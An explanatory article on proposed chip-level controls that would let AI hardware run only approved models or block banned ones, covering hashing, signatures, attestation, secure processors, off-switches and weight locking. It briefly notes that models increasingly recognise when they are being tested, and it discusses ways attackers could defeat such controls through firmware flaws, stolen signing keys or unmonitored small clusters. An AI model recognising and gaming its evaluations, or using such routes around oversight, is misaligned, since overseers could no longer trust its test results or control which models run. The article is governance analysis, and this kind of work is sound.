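# Approved-model lists and banned-model lists in AI chip firmware

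## How a chip could check which model it runs

A model list in chip firmware is a proposed AI control in which the chip itself would store the rule for which AI models it runs. The list could be an allowlist, where the chip runs only the listed models, or a denylist, where it runs anything except them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes both, using the term "blocklist" for the denylist, among 28 ways to verify compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. No AI chip known to be on sale in December 2026 keeps either list. Many chips do check the software that starts them, though, and a model check would reuse most of the parts of that check.

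A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training, which means repeatedly adjusting them using large amounts of data. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference, and it consists mostly of multiplying the user's input, in numerical form, by the weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, and nobody can recall the copies. Once copies are on thousands of private disks, the chip is one of the few places where a rule could still restrict their use. The rule would most likely be in the chip's firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts it and controls what it may do.

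### From the disk to the chip

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). According to NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, a computer loads a model in two steps. It first reads the model's weights from storage into the memory of its central processor, then transfers them to the GPU's memory. In the fastest of NVIDIA's tests, Llama 3 8B, a small language model that takes up 15 gigabytes, loaded in under five seconds.

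Large models do not fit on one chip. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* describes the set-up of Kimi-K2.7-Code, a 554 GiB open-weight model that its operator spread over 16 GPUs, with just under 37 GiB on each. No chip in that system holds the whole file, so none could compute its fingerprint and check it against a list. Either the list has to include fingerprints of the pieces, which vary with the number of chips the operator uses, or a program outside the chip has to verify the complete model.

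On this path, a check could sit in the driver, the firmware or the silicon. The driver is the program on the host computer that the operating system uses to pass work to the GPU. The owner controls that computer, so a check in the driver works only if the owner leaves it in place. Firmware runs on the chip itself. Current data centre GPUs accept only firmware that the maker has signed, and the maker can update it as the list grows. The silicon, meaning the circuits themselves, doesn't change after the chip leaves the factory, so it is a good place for a permanent key but a poor one for a list that has to grow.

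According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas builds the weights of a single model into the transistors of each chip and gets roughly ten times the speed of a GPU. It does this for commercial reasons. Such a chip needs no list, because it cannot load another model.

### Hashes, signatures, roots of trust and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes completely. Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models, names its large files by their hashes. After the operator of Kimi-K2.7-Code rewrote the model across its disks, it confirmed that every bit was the same by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the file names.

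A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can make and anyone can check with the matching public key. According to *Ascend-CC* (2024), Huawei's Ascend AI chips check that their firmware carries the manufacturer's signature each time they start.

A root of trust is the first code and key that a chip accepts without checking. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the root of trust is a small security processor that starts from read-only memory inside the GPU. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and that piece checks the one after it, forming a chain of trust.

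Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what firmware or software it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes its purpose as letting a remote party verify what is running before trusting it. For example, a hospital could request such a statement from a rented GPU before sending it patient records. To enforce a list, a chip must also refuse to run models that the list does not allow, which attestation alone does not do.

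### The two designs, step by step

An allowlist chip would work like this:

1. The computer sends the chip the weights together with a signature from the signing authority, the body whose key approves models.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the weights.
3. Using the authority's public key, which it holds in storage, the firmware checks whether the signature belongs to that hash.
4. If the signature is valid, the model runs. If it is missing or wrong, the chip refuses.

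A denylist chip would work like this:

1. The authority sends out a signed registry with the hashes of banned models, and the firmware stores it.
2. The computer sends the chip the weights.
3. The firmware computes their hash and compares it with the registry.
4. If the hash matches an entry, the chip refuses. If it matches none, the model runs.

By default, a chip with an allowlist blocks any model that the authority has never seen, while a chip with a denylist runs it. If the list is still empty, the allowlist chip runs no models and the denylist chip runs all of them.

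Allowlist and denylist chips also differ in what they have to store. An approved model's file carries its own signature, so an allowlist chip needs to store little more than one public key. (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes putting a regulator's key into firmware in the same way, for licences to use the chip at all.) A denylist chip has to store the list of banned models, though at 32 bytes for a common type of hash, a million entries would take only 32 megabytes. The difference shrinks if the authority wants to be able to withdraw approvals, because an allowlist chip then also has to store a list of cancelled approvals, which is a small denylist.

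Hashing takes time because the firmware has to read every byte. After tuning, Kimi-K2.7-Code took 318 seconds to load, so hashing about 125 megabytes a second on each chip would have kept up with loading. Llama 3 8B, in its fastest test, would have required about 3 gigabytes a second. The delay seems manageable for a model that loads once and runs for weeks, but less so for a service that starts and stops models all day.

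A harder problem is that step 2 of the allowlist assumes the firmware can identify which numbers are weights. A GPU also processes game images and weather forecasts, which arrive as blocks of numbers too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists identifying weights, which an owner may have obscured, as one of the challenges for hardware that certifies AI work. Scher adds that today's proprietary AI hardware and software make it hard for chips to attest to a model's identity. One way around this would be to control the programs as well as the data. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would have AI chips in its most protected zones verify a signature on all code before running it, and an approved program could then do the hashing. But the owner could no longer run any unapproved code on that chip.

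A chip that checks exact hashes cannot recognise a derivative, which is a model made by changing another model's weights. The derivative has a new hash, so a chip with an allowlist refuses it even if the original is approved, and a chip with a denylist runs it even if the original is banned. Similarity matching, which recognises altered copies by their closeness to a listed model, could catch some derivatives, but it might also catch models that merely resemble a banned one.

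### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one million models are in circulation and 50 of them are dangerous. The authority knows about only 20 of the 50, and has put those 20 on its denylist. It has also tested and signed 2,000 models, including one dangerous model that it failed to detect. Every chip carries the denylist, and nobody has altered any file.

| | Harmless models wrongly blocked (of 999,950) | Dangerous models wrongly let through (of 50) |
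|---|---|---|
| No list | 0 | 50 |
| Denylist with 20 entries | 0 | 30 |
| Allowlist with 2,000 entries | 997,951 | 1 |

The allowlist blocks 29 undiscovered dangerous models and 997,951 harmless ones because none of them has a signature. Its advantage comes more from the number of untested models than from the quality of the tests. If the authority signed everything except the 20 models it knew to be dangerous, the allowlist would produce the same results as the denylist. If the authority tested all million models and caught half of the 30 undiscovered dangerous ones, the allowlist would clearly beat the denylist, blocking no harmless models and letting 15 dangerous ones through. At ten tests a day, however, that would take about 274 years.

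Scher leans towards the allowlist because AI capabilities are hard to verify, so an unexamined model might be able to do the forbidden research. The same difficulty makes approvals less reliable. Scher reports that several ways to find or make models fit for an allowlist, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and testing it, all have significant robustness problems. An estimate of one miss in 2,000 may therefore be too optimistic.

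The table also counts models, but how much each model is used matters more in practice. If most people run a few hundred popular models, 2,000 signatures could cover most of what they do, and the burden would fall on people who make or study unusual ones. For example, a researcher who trains an existing model further produces a new file that no authority has seen. The last column has the same limitation, because one dangerous model that slips through can do as much harm as thirty if everyone who wants a dangerous model can download that one.

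### Chips without the list

The example's least realistic assumption is that every chip carries the list. For a chip without it, the top row of the table applies, whichever design the authority has chosen. Scher says that a restriction to approved models works only on monitored chips. Scher also writes, about monitoring models' inputs and outputs, that inference needs relatively few chips, so high confidence would require covering virtually all the relevant clusters. The same applies to lists, because somebody who only wants to run a finished model may need no more than a few machines, whereas enforcement of a ban on very large training runs can focus on very large data centres.

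Chips that carry the list also have to receive its updates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA usually bundles firmware with new driver versions. An owner who keeps an old driver may therefore keep old firmware too. This can hurt the owner under an allowlist, for instance if the authority changes its key and the old firmware rejects every newer approval. Owners lose nothing by missing updates to a denylist, since an old list bans fewer models than a new one, or by missing updates that revoke approvals. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes firmware that logs training runs, anticipates that owners might delay an update until shortly before an inspection, and suggests that chips may have to attest earlier that they have installed it.

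*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a stricter remedy, a security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. The module would solve the update problem for new chips but do little about chips that companies had already bought without it.

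### What chips on sale check today

The chips on sale do not implement either design. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the full set of statements that the company's GPUs can attest to. It has 31 numbered entries about each GPU, including the driver and firmware versions, the hardware model, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is possible. None of them identifies an AI model or its weights.

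NVIDIA runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects these statements at scale. It compares them daily with the values NVIDIA expects, using a program on the host computer that NVIDIA says is read-only. It supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use the service. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to combat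 smuggling, but a chip could satisfy both the bill and NVIDIA's rule while running any model.

NVIDIA also objects in principle to controls that can disable its products. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, and calls such controls single points of failure that would invite attackers. A model list is narrower than a kill switch, since the chip would still run everything the list permits. But part of the objection applies, because anyone who gained control of the signing key could approve a banned model, and anyone who gained control of the registry could ban a harmless one on every chip that accepted the update. CNAS says on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, but concedes that manufacturers do not typically design today's commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker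 with physical access to the hardware.

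## Research proposals for chips that run only approved models

Most research on controls built into AI chips is about preventing someone from training a dangerous model, for example by limiting how much computation a training run can use. Few papers propose restricting which finished models a chip may run, and those that do cover the idea in a paragraph or less. Other papers describe the hardware for such a restriction, but it was mostly designed to limit training or to switch off smuggled chips.

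### The case for an allowlist

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose governance team has proposed an international halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. The halt would include a ban on some AI research. AI models can increasingly do such research themselves, so Scher wants a way to keep chips from running models that are capable of it. Scher's preference for an allowlist rests on a short argument:

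1. Chips should not run any model that can do the banned research.
2. Nobody can reliably show that a model lacks this ability.
3. So a model that nobody has examined might have it.
4. Chips with a denylist run models that nobody has examined, and chips with an allowlist do not.
5. So the chips should have an allowlist.

To approve a model, the authority has to judge that the model cannot do the banned research. If nobody can judge that reliably, even after examining the model, the authority has no good grounds for approving anything, and the argument, taken literally, supports a chip that runs no models at all.

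Scher concedes much of this. Data filtering, refusal training, testing and "unlearning" (further training that tries to remove a skill) are not robust at present, though Scher thinks all four may still add value. Scher also notes that putting an upper limit on what a model can do is not currently feasible, and that today's tests are not robust to models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

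How much this matters depends on how many dangerous models the tests miss. Suppose a share *p* of the models developers submit is dangerous, and the tests catch a share *s* of those and pass every harmless one. The dangerous share among approved models is then *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*). If one submitted model in 100 is dangerous and the tests catch half of them, about one approved model in 200 is dangerous. If the tests catch none, the share stays at one in 100, and the list only reduces the number of models in use.

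A weaker version of the argument seems defensible, in which the authority approves models on their record instead of on tests. Models trained with around 10²² operations have so far appeared innocuous, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute. The authority could sign a few hundred such models without claiming to have measured their limits. For new models, it could rely on how the developer made them. Scher suggests, for instance, that an agreement might cap computer code at 5% of the training data. This approach works only for models trained under supervision, not for weights already published.

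Wrongly refusing a model is also easier to correct than wrongly approving one. The authority can approve a refused model a month later, but it cannot undo the harm a dangerous model has already done. This favours an allowlist even when the tests are poor, as long as the harm from a single dangerous model would be very large. If that harm would be moderate, refusing thousands of harmless models could easily do more damage.

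An allowlist would also make refusal training more useful. Someone who has a model's weights can often train its refusals away, but an allowlist chip would not run the altered copy. Users could still look for prompts that get around the refusals, because prompts don't change the weights.

Scher has limited enthusiasm for approved-model restrictions. The paper ranks its 28 mechanisms within four groups by informally weighing their costs and benefits, and it puts these restrictions last of the five that apply to known chips. It leaves out the least promising ideas, however, so even the lowest-ranked mechanisms were judged promising enough to include.

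### Approving a model together with its program

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an earlier proposal, an "allow list operation stack", which is more specific about what the authority would sign. An international authority would certify operations as narrow as inference with the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, and issue the exact GPU code for each one. AI chips would run only code that the authority had approved, so they would not have to identify the weights themselves.

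Code alone does not identify a model, though. Further training changes a model's weights but usually not their arrangement, so code written for Llama 70B would also run most derivatives of Llama 70B. To approve one model without approving its derivatives, the authority would have to put a hash of the weights in the certificate and have the code check it. Scher and Thiergart don't mention such a check in their short entry.

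Such narrow certificates would burden ordinary users. Running a hundred approved models on ten types of server would require a thousand certificates, and an engineer who found a way to make a model run faster would need a new certificate before using the faster version.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a "disallow list operation stack", which would ban operations instead of models. Their example is backpropagation, the step in training that calculates how each weight should change. They rate the feasibility of the allowlist as medium and estimate two to five years of development. They rate the feasibility of banning operations as low, estimate two to 15 years, and say it may be impossible because backpropagation is mathematically similar to permitted operations. Making the ban work would probably mean replacing today's AI software with approved libraries and stopping developers from writing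 code outside them, which would make the denylist close to an allowlist.

A second reason to prefer allowlists is that it is easier for a chip to recognise the exact form of one approved model than every form of a banned one. This reason does not depend on how good the tests are.

### A treaty that lets old models keep running

The draft treaty shows the kind of rules an approved-model list would have to work within. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (NVIDIA data centre GPUs that cost roughly $31,000 each in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Existing models could keep running. Scher and colleagues write that preventing people from using openly released weights is "not feasible", but that preventing large modifications to them is feasible.

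The treaty contains no list of approved models; its "AI Technique Whitelist" covers training methods. Its article on chip use names inspectors, cameras, power measurements and on-chip mechanisms, including remote deactivation, as ways to detect forbidden training.

The omission probably reflects when the paper was written. The paper said that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, and it warned that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. If that is right, a treaty that limits only training leaves out part of the problem, and a list of permitted models makes more sense.

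The simplest way to add an approved-model list would be to sign every model that exists on the day the treaty takes effect, since the authority would only have to check dates. But the draft also lets anyone train an old model further without permission, as long as the run stays below 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week. Each run would produce an unsigned file. The authority would have to sign these files on request without examining them, or the chips would block models the treaty allows people to make. Signing by date would also approve any dangerous model that already existed.

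The list would not cover smaller clusters in any case. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than twice the size of Kimi-K2.7-Code, the large open-weight model in NVIDIA's loading tests. So a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could run a model of that size. According to the draft, the limit could be lowered to eight H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

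### Hardware that could enforce a list

Offline licensing is the oldest and simplest of the hardware designs. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A regulator signs a small licence file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence matches its identity and has a higher number than any licence it has used before, and then runs until the allowance is used up. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

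Petrie thought that existing chips could have this within a year, because the H100 already checked its firmware's signature and had rollback protection, which prevents an owner from going back to an older version. But the licence only determines how long a chip may run, and the chip does not check what it is running. Petrie counts this as an advantage because it makes the design simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some graphics cards in 2021. That limit had to distinguish one kind of work from another, as a model list would also have to do.

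A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes adding a secure processor between the AI chip and everything else, where it can read and block the data and instructions going in and out. An enclosure around both detects tampering, and a breach wipes their secrets and permanently disables the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The rules are firmware on the secure processor, which accepts a change only if enough of the parties to an agreement have signed it.

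Two of the rules they sketch come close to an approved-model list. Under one, a chip would refuse to run any model above a certain size, or above a certain amount of training computation, unless the model came with a receipt showing that it had passed set evaluations. This rule would depend entirely on those evaluations, and smaller models would run without a receipt. The other rule is less strict. It would normally limit chips to small clusters, but the secure processor could lift that limit for a job that a regulator had signed, such as inference with a model known to be safe. Unapproved models could still run on a small scale.

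Like the security module that CNAS describes, FlexHEG could stop a chip that had not received new firmware for, say, three months. To keep governments from abusing this, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return at any time to a basic set of rules that limits only the size of clusters. That safeguard is sensible for controls on training, but it would leave a large gap in enforcing a model list, because many finished models run well on a small cluster.

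Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the two parts the guarantee processor and the secure enclosure, and compare ways of adding them. As a rough guide, they think the system should add no more than 1–2% to costs in typical cases, or 5% if regulation requires it. Building it into chips would give the best security but take the longest. They estimate one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for developing the most advanced models. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034, though many of the old chips would still be good enough to run finished models. Fitting the parts to existing chips, for example by replacing the component that connects them to the network, would be quicker, but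 an attacker might find the parts easier to detach.

### The off-switch and what it lacks

Offline licensing in firmware has a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets past one check has the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces that check with thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works through the same loop:

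1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner passes this to the authorising body.
2. The authorising body signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
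4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops performing its function until it receives another licence.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block and needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that the whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of its area. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. In the main design, the chip holds only the public key, so an attacker could not bypass the licence by stealing a secret from it.

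This design is still an on/off switch. The paper mentions licences that permit computation only with specific weights in one sentence about future work. To enforce such licences, the chip would need a unit that hashes the weights as they arrive, since a block that adds numbers cannot identify the model they belong to. The licence would have to contain the approved hash, or hashes of pieces of the weights, as well as the nonce. The chip would also have to ensure that the weights in use remained the ones it had hashed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests a looser check for inference, in which chips save snapshots of the weights in memory and an inspector verifies them later. This check could reveal that a chip had run a banned model but would not prevent it.

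The hashing unit might also undo much of the off-switch's security. Ten thousand blocks can check their licences independently, but if they all rely on one unit to identify the loaded model, an attacker only has to defeat that unit. Giving each block its own hashing unit would mean sending all the weights through all 10,000 units. There may be a good compromise, but nobody seems to have published one, and the 0.5% figure does not include one.

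### Locking the weights instead

Another approach puts the restriction on the model's file. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call it model locking and credit the idea to the FlexHEG proposal. The chips that train a model encrypt its weights, and an oversight body holds the keys. The developer can train and test the model, but only authorised chips can decrypt and run it. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that development would take one to five years, and note that locking would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally.

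A big advantage of locking over a list is that it also works against old chips, which cannot read a locked file. The oversight body therefore needs special hardware only where people train the model and where they are allowed to run it.

But locking cannot restrict a model whose weights are already published. Encryption protects a model only while no readable copy is in circulation, and encrypting an open-weight model now would not change the copies people have already downloaded. For the same reason, locking cannot restrict a model trained on chips without the lock.

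Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could also release a locked model to the public. Anyone with a suitable chip could run it, but nobody could modify it without approval. That would preserve much of the benefit of open-weight models for ordinary users, but not for researchers, many of whom need to alter a model to study it.

### The objection from copy protection

The closest precedent that Scher finds for an approved-model list is digital rights management, the encryption and checks that media companies use to prevent copying. Scher says it has a poor track record and cites, among others, a 2003 paper by Biddle and colleagues, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. The basic problem is that the protection has to hold on every copy. Once somebody removes it from one copy of a film, everyone else can share that copy and play it on ordinary equipment.

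This objection applies almost fully to model locking, because a single readable copy of the weights puts the model in the same position as any open-weight model from then on.

A chip that checks a list does not rely on keeping the file secret, so an attacker who unlocks one chip still has to unlock each of the others. The total cost of unlocking *n* chips is *F* + *nc*, where *F* is the cost of finding a method and *c* is the cost of applying it to each chip. For films, *c* is close to zero, so the protection fails once someone finds a method. For chips, *c* depends on what the attacker has to do to each one.

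If the weakness is in the firmware, *c* may be close to zero here too. Petrie warns that if the manufacturer signs a single flawed release, attackers could exploit it indefinitely on every chip last updated before that release. Theft of the signing key would have a similar effect. A list that exists only in firmware is therefore not much more secure than copy protection.

The off-switch is meant to force an attacker to alter each chip physically, which can make *c* high. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 on each, about three times what an H100 cost in 2025. Most people would give up at a much lower cost, because unlocking a chip is pointless once it costs more than buying an older chip with no list. For the same reason, raising the cost of unlocking above the price of an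 older chip achieves little while older chips are easy to buy.

The protection is also weaker for running models than for training them, because running a model takes far fewer chips. At $100,000 a chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost a billion dollars, but unlocking the 16 that ran Kimi-K2.7-Code would cost $1.6 million, plus the cost of finding the method. That would deter individuals and most criminals, but not a government or a well-funded group. The operator of those 16 chips could also offer the model over the internet to other people, who would not have to unlock any chips. Such a service is the nearest equivalent to a leaked film, although it can serve only a limited number of users at once and the authorities can shut it down if they find it.

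## Signed weights on current hardware and the 2026 proposal for GPU certificates

Nobody sells a chip with the licences or secure processors described above, but several parts of an allowlist are already in use. Some publishers sign their models, and current GPUs can prove their state before they receive the key to encrypted weights. Companies built these tools to protect customers from altered files and developers from theft. In 2026 a forum post proposed that GPUs also refuse to load any model without a safety certificate.

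### How publishers sign a model

In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard format for signing models, which they developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the table for splitting text into units. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file and signs a list of the hashes. The signature is a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check them against the signed list.

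The format doesn't restrict whose key signs the files. It can be a company's certified key or one that somebody generated at home and certified themselves. A signature therefore shows which key holder published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show what the model can do. To use the same format for an allowlist, an authority would need chips that accept only its own key.

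NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. To check a model, a user downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs a free program that compares them. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models automatically checks whether the files downloaded correctly, but the signature check is a separate step. A user who skips it can still run the model.

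In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposes making the check automatic in KServe, an open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. Computing the hash while the model downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas rereading the files afterwards added up to 53%.

However, Kliukovkin's design depends on trusting the server and the people who control it. After the check, the files sit on a disk where an operator with enough access could change them. That trust is reasonable when the operator wants the protection, but an allowlist is supposed to restrain the operator, so the chip would have to hash the weights every time they load.

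Spoczynski and Melara of Intel come closer to this in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). They propose computing the hashes on the GPU itself, partly because a central processor can need several minutes for a 100 GB model, and partly because an attacker might change the weights after they are checked but before they are used. In October 2025, hardware attestation of the result still depended on a future Intel feature.

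### The files that people actually run

A signature on the original weights does not cover the compressed copies that many people run at home. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example four instead of 16, so that the model fits in less memory. Quantization produces a new file with a new hash, and someone other than the original developer often makes it.

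Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no usable weights. None of the other 198 included enough detail about how the publisher had made the files for an outsider to reliably reproduce them byte for byte, although the original weights and other inputs were obtainable for up to 148.

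Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of these collections. Using only what the publisher had disclosed on the model's page, they matched one. Seven matched exactly on ordinary PC processors once they added two missing details: a setting used to build the compression software and the number of bits the publisher had used for each part of the model.

If publishers recorded those details, the authority could confirm that a compressed file came from an approved original and sign it for the allowlist without testing it again. At present, it would have to trust the person who made the file or treat the file as a new model. It would also have many files to sign, since a single publisher offered 23 compressed versions of one small model and each would need its own signature.

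People who compress a model themselves would also face the problem that the same software and weights can produce different files on different processors. Liu and Tsai found this on two types of processor in three of the four formats they tested. The differences were harmless, but each one changes the hash. Turning off one option when building the software made all four formats match, with no measurable loss of quality. If everyone adopted that setting, one signature could cover many copies that people compress themselves, which would remove part of the burden on ordinary users. Sharif has drafted an internet standard for signing both original and compressed weights, but a signature on a compressed file does not by itself show that the file came from the original.

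### Releasing a key to a trusted machine

Confidential computing runs a program so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter what it is doing. The processor encrypts or isolates the program's memory, and the hardware can attest that this protection is on. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs.

Its main use for models is to let a developer send secret weights to a customer's machine. NVIDIA presents this as an improvement on two existing arrangements, each of which protects only one of the parties. If the customer uses the model over the internet, the developer's weights stay secret but the customer's data leaves the building. If the developer hands over readable weights, the data stays private but the weights do not. With confidential computing, both can stay secret. The procedure in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release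 Flow* has 12 steps, which come down to these:

1. The developer signs the program that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and specifies which hardware and software may have the key.
2. The customer's server starts the program inside a protected virtual machine and asks a key service for the key.
3. The program obtains a nonce from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The server's processor and GPU produce signed reports about their state, which include the nonce. The reports also cover the program and its settings.
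5. The key service has the reports compared with the values that it expects. Unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature leads to a refusal.
6. If everything matches, the service sends the key into the protected memory, where the program decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

GPU attestation relies on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. In NVIDIA's tests with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, confidential computing reduced each GPU's text output by 1% to 7.5%. Attestation normally happens only at the start, so it does not delay individual answers. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* records that an open-source version of the system reached general release in May 2026.

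GPU attestation gives limited assurance against someone who holds the hardware. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that attestation is meant to resist, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system as difficult to inspect.

### Proving which model runs, and preventing another

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents an early demonstration of this kind of system. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, built the demonstration with Mithril Security, a start-up. In their scenario, the owner of a powerful model leases it to a borrower who runs it on their own machines. The owner wants to prevent the borrower from copying the weights, receive reliable reports of how much the borrower uses the model, and be able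 to switch the model off.

The demonstration put the model inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor. It showed that a set of rules could stay attached to a model on a machine that the model's owner does not control. The institute said the system was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on CPUs, which are slow for this work, and because some attacks on the hardware still needed mitigation. GPUs with confidential computing have since solved much of the speed problem.

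The demonstration has a more basic limit as a precedent for model lists. The off-switch stops the leased model, but the borrower can still run any other model on the same machine. NVIDIA's key release has the same limit. If the customer's server fails the check, the developer withholds the key to that model, but the customer can still run other models on the GPU.

These tools let an owner prove to others which model is running, but an allowlist has to stop an owner from running models that aren't on it. Nertney explains that the H100 has a mode in which confidential computing is off and the chip works as an ordinary GPU, and that the software managing the server sets the mode. An owner who wants to run an open-weight model can therefore leave confidential computing off. The weights are already readable, so nobody can block the model by withholding a decryption key.

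Proof of what a machine is running could still support a rule if the owner needs something from the party requesting the proof. For example, a government could require large data centres to attest regularly to what they are running, and penalise those that cannot. This would use the existing tools for roughly their intended purpose. But inspectors would need to know where the machines are, and the checks would detect a banned model rather than block it.

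### The proposal for GPU certificates

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that a GPU's own software refuse to load a model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold its weights) unless the model has a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. Its author worries that open-weight models will soon be good enough for large cyberattacks. The developer of a closed model can screen what users ask and watch for abuse, but nobody can do this for a model that runs on a stranger's computer.

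The author compares this with the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. A recognised authority issues each certificate, and browsers check it before they trust the connection. The web system shows that authorities can issue certificates on a huge scale and that software all over the world can check them, but it differs from the proposal in several important ways.

A web certificate mainly shows that a site's operator controls its address, which an authority can check automatically in seconds. It does not show that the site is honest, and a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate. A safety certificate for a model would have to show that the model is safe, which is harder to establish, and the author acknowledges that nobody knows how to do so reliably.

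A browser also checks certificates for the benefit of its user, who has no reason to want the check to fail and can often click past the warning. The GPU would be checking on behalf of the public, against the wishes of at least some GPU owners. A website can change its pages every day under one certificate because the certificate is for the address, whereas a model's certificate would have to be for the exact weights, so every change to them would require a new certificate.

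The 2026 proposal suggests approving only original releases, so that the authority does not have to judge whether a model is safe. It assumes that developers generally build reasonable safeguards into the models they publish, so a GPU could accept the published version and refuse altered copies. This is the most practical part of the proposal, because the authority would not need to test anything and publishers' existing signatures could serve as the certificates.

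The assumption is doubtful, though, because developers of open-weight models often also publish a "base" version, which is just as original but has had no training to refuse harmful requests. The authority would also have to decide who counts as a developer. If it let anyone register, anyone could publish an altered model as an original release, but if it chose the developers itself, it would have to judge companies instead of models. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, as the author points out, so an American authority would soon have to decide whether to trust Chinese companies' releases or block models that many Americans use.

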